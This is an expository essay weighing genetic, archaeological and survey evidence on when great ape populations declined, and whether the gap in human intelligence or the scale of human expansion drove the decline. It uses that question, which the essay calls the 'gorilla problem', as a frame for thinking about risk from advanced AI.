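# When great apes declined, and whether human intelligence or human expansion explains it

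## The claim about timing, and how past ape numbers are known

The great apes are humans' closest living relatives, and four kinds survive. Chimpanzees live across west, central and east Africa, while bonobos live only in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as Yousaf, Liu and colleagues note in *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* (2021). The Congo River basin separates the two gorilla species, a western one and a much rarer eastern one. Orangutans are the only great apes in Asia. One species lives on Borneo and two on Sumatra, but orangutans once ranged from southern China to Java.

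In a familiar account of their decline, apes lived alongside cognitively modern humans, meaning people with roughly the inborn mental abilities of people today, for tens of thousands of years without a major fall in numbers, and then collapsed in the twentieth century. The collapse has good support. *Using Deep Learning to Automate Orangutan Nest Detections on Aerial Images* puts the loss at more than 80% in about 75 years for all three orangutan species. The earlier stability is much harder to check, since nobody counted apes 50,000 years ago, or even in 1900.

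People who write about advanced AI care about the timing because they use the apes as a precedent for humanity's position beside more intelligent machines, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the gorilla problem. If apes were in danger as soon as a cleverer species appeared, their history is a reason to worry about machine intelligence itself, but if the danger came only after that species had multiplied and industrialised, it is a reason to worry about the spread of machines through the world.

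### What the two explanations predict

The cognitive gap is the difference in individual mental ability between two species, here humans and other great apes. The gap view is that this difference is the main source of danger to the weaker species, while the scale view is that the main source is the scale of the dominant species' expansion, meaning its population, its use of land and materials, and the reach of its technology.

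The two views imply different dates for the decline. Researchers dispute when cognitively modern humans first appeared, but they usually assume that inborn ability has changed little since then. If so, the gap in intelligence between humans and apes has stayed nearly constant. If that gap explains the decline, ape numbers should have dropped soon after these humans reached the apes' forests, and farming and industry should have made comparatively little difference later. The scale view implies that apes suffered modest losses while humans were sparse foragers, heavier losses as farmers spread, and the worst losses in the industrial age.

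Borneo offers a cleaner test than Africa, where apes and humans evolved on the same continent. Sharma, Arora and colleagues (2012), in *Effective Population Size Dynamics and the Demographic Collapse of Bornean Orang-Utans*, date the first hunter-gatherers in Southeast Asia to about 40,000 years ago and the first farmers to 4,000 or 5,000 years ago. A collapse around the time hunter-gatherers arrived would count against the scale view, while one that began only with farming or chainsaw logging would count against the gap view, unless its defenders could explain the delay.

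Human numbers changed enormously over the same period. The two oldest figures in the table below come from the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation that has estimated how many people have ever lived. For 1 CE and 1900, the table gives the lowest and highest estimates in the United States Census Bureau's compilation of historical figures. Today's figure is the United Nations projection for 2026.

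| Time | World population | Source | Main way of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 years ago | no reliable figure | none | foraging, mostly in Africa |
| 50,000 years ago | about 2 million (very uncertain) | Population Reference Bureau | foraging, spreading across Asia |
| 10,000 years ago | about 5 million (uncertain) | Population Reference Bureau | foraging, with the first farming |
| 1 CE | 170–400 million (uncertain) | US Census Bureau | farming |
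| 1900 | 1.55–1.76 billion | US Census Bureau | farming, with growing industry |
| Today | about 8.3 billion | United Nations | industry, services and mechanised farming |

The prehistoric entries are little better than informed guesses, but a several-fold error would not change the overall trend much, because human numbers have grown roughly a thousandfold in 10,000 years.

### What a genome records

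Past ape numbers are harder to work out than human ones, and the evidence that reaches furthest back comes from whole genomes. An ape inherits two copies of each stretch of DNA, one from each parent, and both descend from a single copy in some earlier animal. The smaller the population, the more recent that shared ancestor tends to be. Recombination shuffles DNA in every generation, so different stretches of one genome trace back to ancestors that lived at different times. A single animal's genome therefore provides a large sample of its population's history.

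The standard tool for reading that history is the pairwise sequentially Markovian coalescent, or PSMC, which Mather, Traves and Ho (2019) explain in *A practical introduction to sequentially Markovian coalescent methods for estimating demographic history*. The program moves along the genome in blocks of 100 DNA letters and records whether the two copies differ anywhere in each block. From the pattern of differences and an assumed mutation rate, it infers how long ago each stretch had its common ancestor. It infers a small population for periods in which many stretches had their common ancestors.

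Few stretches of the genome have a common ancestor in the very recent past, so the method works poorly near the present. In human data, PSMC is unreliable for the last 20,000 years, while a successor that compares several genomes can estimate population sizes up to about 2,000 years ago. Van der Valk, Jensen and colleagues (2024) used a refined version of the method on gorillas in *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics*. Their curves run from about two million to 10,000 years ago and show a population of around 40,000 a million years ago and a long decline that starts about 200,000 years ago.

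That 40,000 is an effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same genetic variation. The number of animals alive, called the census size, is usually well above the effective size. The main reason is that some animals leave far more offspring than chance alone would produce, as Waples explains in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* (2024); an uneven sex ratio generally matters less.

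Effective population size is hard to convert reliably into census size. According to *Effective population size and Ne/N ratio for two populations of Northern chamois*, conservationists often assume that effective size is a tenth of census size, but a calculation from life histories gives an average ratio of 0.749 for mammals. *Primate DNA suggests long-term stability of an African rainforest* estimates a ratio of 0.15 to 0.25 for red colobus monkeys in Uganda. Yousaf and colleagues put the bonobo's long-term effective size at 11,900 to 23,800. A ratio of a tenth would imply 119,000 to 238,000 bonobos, while a ratio of 0.749 would imply only about 16,000 to 32,000. A ratio measured in a living population also may not apply to an average over hundreds of thousands of years.

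### How a divided population imitates a shrinking one

A worse problem is that the curve can fall when the population did not. Chikhi, Rodríguez and colleagues (2017), in *The IICR (inverse instantaneous coalescence rate) as a summary of genomic diversity*, work out why. If T is the time back to the common ancestor of two gene copies, then what PSMC estimates for each moment t in the past is

P(T > t) / f(t),

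where P(T > t) is the chance that the two lines of descent have not yet met by t, and f(t) is the probability density of their meeting at t. In a single, randomly mating population this ratio equals the population size. In a population split into partly isolated groups it does not.

Their example has ten groups of 1,000 gene copies each, with one migrant copy entering each group every ten generations. The total is 10,000 and never changes. Two copies from the same animal usually trace back to a common ancestor inside the home group fairly soon, so the recent part of the curve sits near 1,000. But sometimes one line of descent leads into another group, and the two lines cannot meet until migration brings them back into the same group. With migration this rare, the ancient part of the curve approaches N(n − 1)/M, where N is the size of a group, n is the number of groups and M is the number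 of migrants entering each group per generation. Here that is 1,000 × 9 / 0.1, or 90,000. Anyone who read the curve as population size would report a crash from 90,000 to 1,000.

Mather and colleagues point out that when a population's structure changes but its size stays constant, one can always construct a false history of rises and falls that fits the ancestral dates as closely as one likes. More data of the same kind will therefore not settle whether size or structure changed. This problem directly affects apes, because rivers and mountains divide their populations. It casts doubt on the gorilla decline from 200,000 years ago and on a similar one in the chimpanzees of Guinea-Bissau, where *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* also places the start of the last fall around 200,000 years ago.

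### Dating the last few thousand years

For more recent times, geneticists use microsatellites, short repetitive stretches of DNA whose length mutates quickly. These are mainly informative about the most recent thousands of years, according to *PSMC-FAC*, a paper on correcting PSMC for low-quality genomes. The orangutan study by Sharma and colleagues shows both how such markers can be used and how much their dates can vary. The team compared 12 microsatellites in 126 orangutans from six sites on Borneo, using a model in which a stable population starts to shrink at an unknown date.

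The median estimate of effective population size fell at every site, from about 5,900–7,200 to 60–200. To find out how much of this apparent decline was due to population structure, the team pooled animals from separate groups within two regions and repeated the analysis, since a pooled sample reflects the whole region's history better than a sample from one group. The present-day estimates rose to 400 in one pool and 2,984 in the other. So structure had exaggerated the decline, probably by a lot, but some decline remained.

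The estimated date of the decline depends heavily on the assumed length of an orangutan generation. If a generation lasts 8 years, the age at which females in one district first breed, the median dates for the start of the decline range from 358 to 1,499 years ago. If it lasts 25 years, which fits long-term field studies better, they range from 1,188 to 4,685 years ago. The paper's headline range of 200 to 2,000 years therefore fits the less realistic 8-year figure better. With either figure, the evidence favours a start after the first farmers arrived and before modern logging.

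The model allows for only one decline, which may be its most serious limitation for the question of timing. If a population declined twice, the model can return a date between the two declines, when nothing happened. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of African elephants that found signs of trouble about 4,000 years ago and of heavy poaching in the 1970s, yet the method dated the decline to roughly 2,500 years ago. An orangutan "collapse" dated to the age of farmers could likewise reflect the combined effects of early hunting and recent deforestation.

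### Skulls, diaries and nests

Museum specimens cover about the last century, sometimes a little more. DNA from an old skin or tooth can be compared directly with that of living apes from the same place, without reconstructing the deep past. But the origin recorded on a specimen's label can be unreliable. In *The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan*, Meijaard, Ni’matullah and colleagues (2021) investigated a skeleton in Florence described as coming from Palembang, about 800 km from the nearest living orangutans. They found that it had been bought from a London dealer in 1889 and that the animal may have come from elsewhere on Sumatra. Old written sightings raise similar doubts. The team accepted some second-hand reports of orangutans but set aside stories of the *orang-pendek*, a human-like forest creature, while acknowledging that some of these stories could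 describe orangutans.

Hunters' and collectors' records can also yield numbers. Meijaard, Welsh and colleagues (2010), in *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present*, analysed 59 expeditions and surveys in little-disturbed forest on Borneo, adjusting for the length of each trip. Among trips that met any orangutans, the expected rate fell sixfold, from 0.51 animals a day in 1850 to 0.08 in 2005. But modern surveyors often look for nests rather than the animals. When the team included only the recent surveys that searched for orangutans directly, the modern rate rose to 0.18, which reduces the drop to about threefold. Sightings also may not change in proportion to density, so neither figure directly measures population loss.

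Systematic counts of apes began only around 1980, and most are counts of nests. Apes usually build a new nest to sleep in every night. Surveyors count the nests along a line and convert that number into a number of animals by estimating how often the animals build and how long a nest lasts. Small errors in estimating how long nests last greatly change the result. *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama Malua, Sabah, Malaysia* (Ancrenaz, Ambu and colleagues, 2010) describes an unusually thorough survey of commercial forests in Malaysian Borneo, which recorded 3,199 nests from the air and 1,111 from the ground and estimated 2,580 orangutans. The paper's text gives limits of 968 and 7,275 for that estimate, while its table gives 1,295 and 5,866. In both cases the upper limit is more than four times the lower one.

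No single method covers the whole period from the first cognitively modern humans to the present. The gorilla curves stop 10,000 years ago, microsatellites cannot clearly separate events thousands of years apart, and nest counts cover less than half a century. Researchers could easily miss a steep loss 8,000 years ago, while repeated surveys would detect a loss of a third between 1990 and 2010. Some of the apparent concentration of ape decline in the twentieth century may therefore be due to better evidence for that period. The choice of baseline, the earlier figure against which a decline is measured, adds to the effect, because a survey that starts from 1980 leaves out earlier losses.

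The bias can also run the other way, because long-lived animals lose genetic diversity slowly. A recent population crash may leave little trace in their DNA, and a geneticist could mistake an older event for the main one.

### Slow breeding and the 1% limit

It takes very few killings to push an ape population down, because apes breed so slowly. In the orangutan model that Seaman, Voigt and colleagues built for *Capacity for recovery in Bornean orangutan populations when limiting offtake* (2024), a breeding female has a 16.7% chance of giving birth in any year, or an average of one infant every six years. *Conservation Strategies for Orangutans* puts the fastest possible growth of an undisturbed population at 2% a year and says that probably not many wild populations grow that fast.

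Conservationists often quote a rule that any orangutan population will eventually die out if hunting removes more than about 1% of adults a year. The rule comes from simulations by Marshall, Lacy and colleagues (2009), in *Orangutan population biology, life history, and conservation*, where the outcome also depended on habitat. As Meijaard and colleagues summarise it, a loss of 1% a year shrank populations in the best habitat without wiping them out. In poorer forest, such as forest on high ground, the same loss led to extinction whatever the starting size, so hunters who took one animal a year from a population of 100 would eventually wipe it out. Higher rates were unsustainable everywhere.

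Annual losses of 1% had a milder effect in the newer model, by Seaman and colleagues. Simulated populations with those losses still grew by 60 to 71% over 250 years, compared with 123 to 159% with no losses. They fell by about 76% at annual losses of 2%, and by more than 99% at 4%. The two models' results probably differ partly because the newer one let orangutans spread into suitable lowland forest across Borneo that they do not now occupy. Populations seem to start declining at annual losses somewhere between 1 and 2% where there is good unoccupied forest, and at or below 1% where there is not.

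Such a low threshold makes it harder to test the two views against each other. A handful of foragers with blowpipes could exceed it, so early losses may have been large even where few people lived. The losses would also be hard to detect, then or now. A population that shrinks by 1% a year halves in about 70 years, too slowly for one hunter to notice much. It falls to a thousandth of its size in about 700 years, which is a very short time on a whole-genome curve.

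## Foragers and apes, from 150,000 to 5,000 years ago

Foragers could only have hunted apes where the two shared a forest, and archaeologists long believed that they rarely did. The argument was that people could not settle in rainforest without sophisticated tools or outside trade, because the vegetation is dense, animals are hard to find, and starch and fat are scattered. Scerri, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Tropical forests in the deep human past*, call this reasoning circular. Because archaeologists believed it, they searched coasts and grasslands and found people there. The shortage of finds from the forest, where fossils preserve poorly, then seemed to confirm the belief.

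### People in the rainforest

The oldest clear evidence of people in wet African forest comes from Bété I, a quarry site about 20 km north of Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire. An Ivorian and Russian team dug there between 1982 and 1993 and found stone tools, including heavy picks, but the dates for the tools were unreliable. Ben Arous, Blinkhorn and colleagues found the old trench in 2020, cut back its walls and took fresh samples (*Humans in Africa's wet tropical forests 150 thousand years ago*, 2025).

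They used two dating methods, optically stimulated luminescence and electron spin resonance, which both estimate how long grains of quartz have been buried. Natural radiation slowly traps electrons in the crystal and sunlight releases them, so the number of trapped electrons indicates the time since burial. The luminescence age for the level of the deepest tools was 146,000 years, give or take 9,000. The spin resonance ages were older but agreed within their larger margins of error.

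The forest evidence is just as important, because a site in rainforest today may have stood in grassland then. In nine samples, 82–96% of the phytoliths, microscopic silica bodies that form inside plants, came from trees and shrubs. The pollen came largely from rainforest, swamp and riverside species. Pollen can blow in from elsewhere, but the team also found fragments of anthers, the pollen-bearing parts of flowers, which suggests that whole flowers fell there. Before this work, the oldest secure date for people in African rainforest was about 18,000 years ago.

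The evidence from Bété I is limited, though. No bone survived, so the link to *Homo sapiens* is inferred from the date, and nobody can tell whether these people ate chimpanzees or even met them. The original tool collection disappeared during the civil war of 2011, and quarrying destroyed the site soon after the team's visit.

*Social ties in the Congo Basin* (Boyette, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of modern humans from at least 40,000 years ago in the basin, which is home to gorillas, bonobos and many chimpanzees. Genetic estimates suggest that the ancestors of today's forest foragers separated from those of the region's Bantu-speaking farmers about 70,000 years ago, then split into western and eastern branches 20,000 to 30,000 years ago, probably when a drier climate broke up the forest. Scerri and colleagues report much older cobble tools from Elarmékora in Gabon, made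 at least 620,000 years ago, long before our species existed.

People reached the Southeast Asian mainland at least 70,000 years ago and western Sumatra between 73,000 and 63,000 years ago, according to *Orangutans venture out of the rainforest and into the Anthropocene* (Spehar, Sheil and colleagues, 2018). They were on Borneo's northern coast by 50,000 years ago. Sharma and colleagues assumed a much later arrival, 40,000 years ago, in their genetic study of Bornean orangutans. But people probably did not move in any numbers into the interiors of Borneo and Sumatra, where orangutans survive today, until about 12,000 years ago, and in many places much later.

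### When people became cognitively modern

The length of the coexistence also depends on when these people acquired minds like ours. *Expanding the causal menu*, a paper on explanations of human evolution, recounts that the standard answer was long a sudden "revolution" in Europe about 50,000 years ago. Then archaeologists found beads, engravings, worked ochre and burials at older African sites. According to *Neuroimaging supports the representational nature of the earliest human engravings*, many researchers took these finds to mean that modern cognition arose in Africa with our species, about 200,000 years ago, while others disputed the connection.

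*Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, a paper on southern African stone tools, summarizes the main positions. Richard Klein argues that a genetic mutation affecting the brain caused an abrupt change in Africa 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks see a slow accumulation already under way 200,000 to 150,000 years ago. Nicholas Conard proposes several origins at different times.

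*The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* gives an intermediate date, placing the turning point about 100,000 years ago. Earlier inventions were typically followed by hundreds of thousands of years of little change, but from then on new techniques began to build on older ones. *The mystery of language evolution* similarly describes what the earliest *Homo sapiens* left behind as "remarkably archaic".

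All these dates depend on a weak inference from objects to mental ability. *What made us "hunter-gatherers of words"* objects that supporters of a late leap never properly explained why a bead or a cave painting requires a modern mind. It also criticizes the assumption that whatever is not recent must be very old. People with fully modern brains may have left plain tools for 100,000 years because they were few and scattered and kept losing what they had learned. A late burst of invention could then reflect cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations, with no change in inborn ability. Objects alone cannot easily rule that out, so the early dates remain possible even though the impressive finds are mostly late.

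The table compares an early origin with Klein's late one.

| Forest | Earliest evidence of people (years ago) | Years shared with modern minds, early origin | Years shared, change 50,000–40,000 years ago | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West African wet forest | about 150,000 | about 150,000 | up to 50,000 | Ben Arous and colleagues |
| Congo Basin | at least 40,000 | at least 40,000 | 40,000–50,000 | Boyette and colleagues |
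| Western Sumatra | 73,000–63,000 | 63,000–73,000 | up to 50,000 | Spehar and colleagues |
| Northern Borneo | about 50,000 | about 50,000 | up to 50,000 | Spehar and colleagues |
| Interiors of Borneo and Sumatra | mostly 12,000 or less | mostly 12,000 or less | mostly 12,000 or less | Spehar and colleagues |

The dispute changes the estimated length of coexistence threefold in West Africa but doesn't affect it in the interior of Borneo. Even on Klein's date, apes and cognitively modern people shared some forests for about 40,000 years, or roughly 1,600 ape generations. They therefore coexisted for "tens of thousands of years" on any of these accounts, but this doesn't establish whether apes avoided serious losses during that time.

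### The orangutans' lost range

Whatever the cause, orangutans suffered a major decline long before the twentieth century. *Rewilding the tropics, and other conservation translocations strategies* reports that in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, they lived from about 30 degrees north in southern China, near the latitude of Hangzhou, to Java. By the end of that period they survived only on Borneo and Sumatra, an area that Spehar and colleagues put at about 20% of the original range. The fossils are too sparse to date the contraction closely, but genetic data suggest that the Sumatran population had fallen sharply by about 24,000 years ago.

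Spehar's team also argues that orangutans became scarcer where they survived. Its 14 fossil sites yielded 0.84 orangutan specimens for every specimen of an Old World monkey, while 13 modern sites have only 0.04 living orangutans per monkey. This roughly twentyfold difference is weak evidence of a decline, because it compares counts of teeth and pieces of skull with numbers of living animals per square kilometre. Anything that favoured the preservation of large teeth would inflate the difference. The team also left out fossil sites with 20 or fewer orangutan specimens, which probably raises the fossil ratio further.

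The direct evidence of hunting comes from Niah Cave in northern Borneo, which people used from about 50,000 to 4,000 years ago. Mongabay's *It's déjà vu for orangutans, devastated by climate change and hunting* (2018), a news report based on interviews with the researchers, explains that orangutans do not gather in caves to die and that charring on their bones points to cooking. People there were eating orangutans by the end of the Pleistocene and possibly as early as 45,000 years ago. Tree-living primates of all kinds made up about 15% of the animal remains before 35,000 years ago and between 23 and 49% around 12,000 years ago. Over the same period, bone points and stingray spines appeared in the cave, probably used as tips for light throwing spears or arrows. Orangutans disappear from the deposits during the Holocene, the warm period that began about 12,000 years ago.

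Spehar and colleagues see this as a local example of a regional change. A hunter with a bow can kill an animal 20 metres up a tree that would be very hard to kill with a heavy thrusting spear, and orangutans are large, slow and conspicuous. Because they breed slowly, a modest rise in kills could have wiped them out. The team compares their disappearance to that of Madagascar's giant lemurs and the moas, New Zealand's large flightless birds, which died out within a thousand years of people's arrival.

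The dates do not fit this argument very well. By the team's own account, projectile weapons became widespread in Southeast Asia only around 12,000 years ago, when orangutans had already lost most of their range. The fall on Sumatra came about 12,000 years before that, and the signs of people burning and clearing forest there go back only 11,000 years, or possibly 18,000. New weapons could have wiped out the last populations on the mainland, but they are a poor explanation for the earlier losses. In the Mongabay report, co-author Terry Harrison suggests that older weapons may have been enough on the mainland, where orangutans lived in more open woodland and hunters could reach them more easily. But according to the same report, nobody has found specific evidence of hunting there, and the mainland accounted for much of the lost range.

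### Climate or hunters

The rival explanation is that the forest shrank. During the coldest part of the last ice age, 24,000 to 18,000 years ago, Southeast Asia became cooler, drier and more seasonal, and open savanna replaced large areas of closed forest. Orangutans need a lot of fruit to feed their large bodies and brains, so long lean seasons would have hurt them more than they hurt gibbons or macaques. By the time the forest grew back, rising seas had cut Borneo and Sumatra off from the mainland, so the orangutans that survived there could not return. Two fossil sites, Batu Caves in Malaysia and Punung in Java, fit this account well because the vegetation there opened up before orangutans disappeared. The loss of forest also matches the timing of the decline on Sumatra better than the spread of projectiles does.

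Spehar and colleagues counter the climate account by pointing out that orangutans had already survived repeated cold, dry periods of similar severity. They had lived in both fairly open woodland and dense forest, and at Niah they persisted through several changes of vegetation. Their survival through earlier cold periods is the best argument for human involvement, because the last ice age was the first in which these orangutans faced *Homo sapiens*. An earlier human species, *Homo erectus*, had been in the region for more than a million years, but it does not seem to have hunted large animals efficiently enough to wipe them out.

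Gibbons had much the same Pleistocene distribution as orangutans but have kept most of it into modern times. Harrison credits their speed and small size, which make them hard to catch and hardly worth hunting, while supporters of the climate account credit their smaller appetites. Since both explanations predict that gibbons would fare better than orangutans, their survival alone doesn't favor either one. But Spehar's team counters the climate account by noting that orangutans often eat a wider range of foods than the gibbons living beside them, and so should have coped with a change in the forest at least as well.

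The survival of orangutans on Borneo and Sumatra also does little to show whether climate or hunting caused the decline elsewhere. The interiors of those islands kept their forest through the ice age, and people were slow to settle them, so the survival fits both explanations.

Better dates could show whether hunting or climate was mainly responsible for the orangutans' disappearance. If it was hunting, orangutans should have vanished soon after well-armed people arrived, even where fossil pollen shows that the forest remained. If it was climate, they should have vanished along with the trees, whether or not anyone was there to hunt them. Many of the current dates have margins of error too wide for this test. Charred or butchered orangutan bones from southern China or the Southeast Asian mainland would also considerably strengthen the case that hunters were responsible.

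Spehar and colleagues conclude that orangutans had always declined when the climate was poor and recovered when it improved, until hunting and burning prevented the last recovery. This mixed explanation is probably right, but it is hard to refute because it fits any split between human and climatic causes. An earlier genetic paper, *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse in Orang-utans*, also raises the possibility that early foragers and farmers explain why some islands lost their orangutans.

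If hunters did play a large part, neither view of the danger fits the episode well. Hunters would have helped to remove an ape from most of its range when the world held only a few million people, which is earlier and heavier damage than the scale view predicts. But people had lived in the region for roughly 50,000 years before the contraction was complete. A gap in intelligence that existed from the start does not explain that delay, though a change in weapons or climate might.

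### The fall in western gorillas

No African site has a record of gorillas or chimpanzees comparable to Niah's record of orangutans. Forest soils have preserved almost no ape fossils from this period, so the evidence from Africa comes from genomes. *Discovery of gorilla MHC-C expressing C1 ligand for KIR*, a paper on gorilla immune genes, summarizes several genome studies as dating a fourfold fall in the effective population size of western lowland gorillas to between 30,000 and 50,000 years ago.

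In *Long-read sequence assembly of the gorilla genome*, Gordon, Huddleston and colleagues (2016) assembled a much more complete gorilla genome and used it to repeat the standard PSMC analysis on four western lowland gorillas. The older reference genome had more than 400,000 gaps, and software had probably matched some DNA fragments to the wrong places, which created false differences between an animal's two copies. With the new reference, the estimated population 50,000 years ago was significantly larger, so earlier studies may have understated the decline since then by a factor of about 1.5.

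Earlier PSMC curves showed western gorillas increasing about 40,000 years ago and then dropping, but when van der Valk and colleagues applied their refined method, they found a small increase at most. In their results, the drop is the latest part of the long decline that began about 200,000 years ago. Other models date a fall of more than fivefold to as late as 23,000 years ago.

A fall about 50,000 years ago would coincide with Klein's proposed change in the human brain, which would give the gap view some support, while a fall 23,000 years ago would coincide with the shrinking of Africa's equatorial forests in the last ice age. Evidence from other gorillas counts against the first reading and perhaps favours the second. In the same analysis by van der Valk and colleagues, eastern gorillas began to diverge from western ones about 150,000 years ago and have had a small effective population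 ever since, while the Cross River gorillas of Nigeria and Cameroon entered a steeper decline about 80,000 years ago. Both changes began too early for a mutation in humans 50,000 years ago to have caused them.

Gorillas also seem to have recovered when their habitat did. *Significant loss of mitochondrial diversity within the last century* infers that Grauer's gorillas, an eastern subspecies, increased between 7,500 and 2,500 years ago, as forest spread in central Africa. People had by then lived in the Congo Basin for more than 30,000 years, so forest cover probably affected gorilla numbers more than hunting did in this period, though hunting can't be ruled out. The earlier break-up of the forest may also have divided the population, which would make the decline inferred from genomes look larger than it was. Without bones, nobody can tell how many gorillas died or whether people killed any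 of them.

### Why apes survived at all

Evidence from Bété I and Niah that people lived in rainforest has largely ruled out the oldest explanation for the apes' survival, that the forest kept people out. Boyette and colleagues add that present-day foragers in the Congo Basin can live entirely from the forest for long periods, partly because the yam scraps they throw away sprout in the sunlight of their old camps. But the forest may still have kept human numbers down, because its foods can lack iodine and it harbours many parasites. Congo Basin foragers show signs of natural selection in genes that affect immunity and the thyroid, which suggests that these hardships affected who survived. The late settlement of inland Borneo and Sumatra is the clearest evidence that some apes were out of people's reach.

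The explanation that hunting tools were limited has better support, at least in Asia, where tree-living prey increased at Niah as new weapons appeared. People do not seem to have lacked the intelligence to hunt such prey. Scerri and colleagues report that people in Sri Lanka were hunting monkeys and using bows and arrows 45,000 years ago, more than 30,000 years before such weapons became common in Southeast Asia. The explanation is weaker for Africa, because gorillas spend much of their time on the ground, where a spear is enough to hunt them.

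African apes may also have learned, or evolved, to avoid human hunters over hundreds of thousands of years of living alongside them. This would fit with Africa losing fewer of its large animals than other continents did, and it might help explain why orangutans lost so much of their range. However, direct evidence is lacking. The finds from Gabon show that early toolmakers lived near apes' ancestors, but not that they hunted them. Orangutans also lived alongside *Homo erectus* for a very long time.

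The small number of people is probably the most important reason, and also the hardest to test. But Spehar and colleagues note that orangutans are missing from some Bornean forests that look suitable and where nomadic foragers such as the Punan ranged in recent centuries. In one such area, between 27 and 90% of the captive orangutans that conservationists released were still alive after three years, so the habitat may not be the problem. The team suspects that these foragers, who followed game, did more harm to orangutans than settled rice farmers, who hunted mostly around their fields. If so, low numbers would have protected apes only where there were also large areas that hunters seldom visited.

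## Species lost to small human populations

Many other large animals that lived alongside foragers did far worse than the apes. Of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammal weighing a tonne or more that lived during roughly the last 130,000 years, only 11 were still alive in the year 1000, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024). Most of Australia's megafauna (large animals, usually those above about 45 kg) disappeared between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. The American losses began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Islands generally lost their megafauna later, New Caledonia about 3,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago.

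Many of these species died out before anyone farmed, and researchers have argued about the cause for 200 years. If people were responsible, foragers caused extinctions across whole continents, which would pose the same problem for the scale view as the orangutans' lost range does.

### The survivors declined too

Fossils can show that a species vanished, but they reveal much less about how the surviving species fared. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) studied 139 living species using PSMC, the method that infers population history from a single genome. The smallest was a 22 kg kangaroo, included so that Australia would have enough species.

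The trend was clearly downward in 126 of the 139 species (91%), and steeper in heavier animals. These trends cover each species' whole curve, which usually goes back more than two million years, so they don't show when the decline began. To date it, the team fitted two straight lines to the curves and estimated from the data where the lines met. They met about 50,000 years ago worldwide, and between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago in individual regions. In the fitted model, effective population size fell by about 3% from one million to 50,000 years ago, and by about 89% after that.

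To find the cause, the team first fitted climate models to each species' history up to 100,000 years ago and used them to predict its population after that. The best of these models did well until about 75,000 years ago, then increasingly overestimated the populations. The team next compared 12 models that used only climate, four that used only the presence of people, and 16 that used both. The best model used only the presence of people. In it, a population changes along an S-shaped curve once people reach its region, which for most species meant a decline that gradually sped up. A model that used both factors matched the data slightly more closely but was worse at predicting data left out of the fitting, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise.

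The comparison somewhat favored the human explanation. A model that lets a population fall after people arrive can fit almost any late decline, whatever its cause. Temperature and rainfall go up and down with each ice age, so models based on them can't easily produce a lasting decline. The climate models also failed most badly in the last 25,000 years, where population curves from single genomes are least reliable. In the Americas, the decline began before people are known to have arrived. Bergman and colleagues suggest that cooling started the decline there, or that people arrived earlier than archaeologists think.

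They also acknowledge that a divided population can look like a shrinking one, but argue that 139 such different species are unlikely to have been divided in ways that mimic a simultaneous decline. This answers doubts about individual species well, but it is less convincing against a bias that might affect the method's results for all of them, since most large mammals live in partly separated groups.

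The paper estimates that the number of large mammals fell from about 1.1 billion to 80 million, but the lower figure comes from modern counts, so the estimate doesn't isolate the losses caused by foragers. The paper also cites estimates of about 30 million bison in nineteenth-century North America and 27 million African elephants before the ivory trade. If these are even roughly right, some large species were still abundant after thousands of years of hunting and lost most of their numbers in the last two centuries.

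The paper's main text does not single out any great ape. The university's press release, *People, not the climate, found to have caused the decline* (2023), lists the eastern gorilla among the mammals that declined most. But the species has had a small effective population for about 150,000 years, so much of its decline may have happened long before the worldwide decline began. The chimpanzee decline in *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* also starts too early to match the worldwide one. The global pattern is therefore not a reliable guide to when great apes declined.

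A newer and broader analysis found a smaller human effect. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Global spatiotemporal patterns of demographic fluctuations in terrestrial vertebrates*, reconstructed the population histories of 527 species, including 238 mammals and 266 birds. Mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians all declined from the last warm period, about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, to the coldest part of the ice age. Birds and amphibians then recovered, while mammals and reptiles kept declining. They found harmful human effects only around the end of the ice age, in northern Eurasia, Australia and Oceania, and not in the tropical regions where apes live.

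Because Li's team included animals of all sizes, a strong effect on the largest could easily be hidden by the average. But their finding that bats also kept declining after the coldest period is still a problem for the hunting explanation, since spear hunters are unlikely to have caused that decline.

### A disputed case in North America

North America lost 37 genera of mammals near the end of the ice age, and two teams have drawn opposite conclusions about the cause from the same radiocarbon dates. The main proposed causes are the Clovis people, who made grooved spear points between about 13,150 and 12,850 years ago, and the Younger Dryas, a cold spell from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago.

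In *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, Broughton and Weitzel (2018) estimated changes in population size from 521 dates on megafauna remains and 938 from archaeological sites, reasoning that larger populations leave more datable material. Across the United States, mammoths, horses and sabre-toothed cats declined in Clovis times as human numbers rose, which is consistent with hunting. The cats may have declined because people killed their prey. Mastodons and Shasta ground sloths declined only in the cold spell that followed, when human numbers were also falling. Counting regional results separately, Broughton and Weitzel attribute three cases to hunting, five to climate and one to both.

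In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) object to how that analysis handled the dates. A radiocarbon date is a spread of possible dates. When researchers add many spreads together, a bump in the curve may mean more animals or only reflect uncertainty in the dating. Stewart's team drew many possible sequences of events from the same data, ran a regression on each and pooled the results. They found no relation between human and animal numbers, either for all species together or by species and region, but animal numbers fell as temperatures fell.

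This seriously weakens the idea that a rapidly growing population of hunters swept across the continent. It is weaker evidence that people played no part, as Stewart and colleagues accept. Even without population growth, a few hunters could have killed enough mammoths to change the vegetation for other animals, or wiped out species already in decline. The sample is also small for a continent, and archaeologists have looked hardest for animal remains from the period when they expected to find people.

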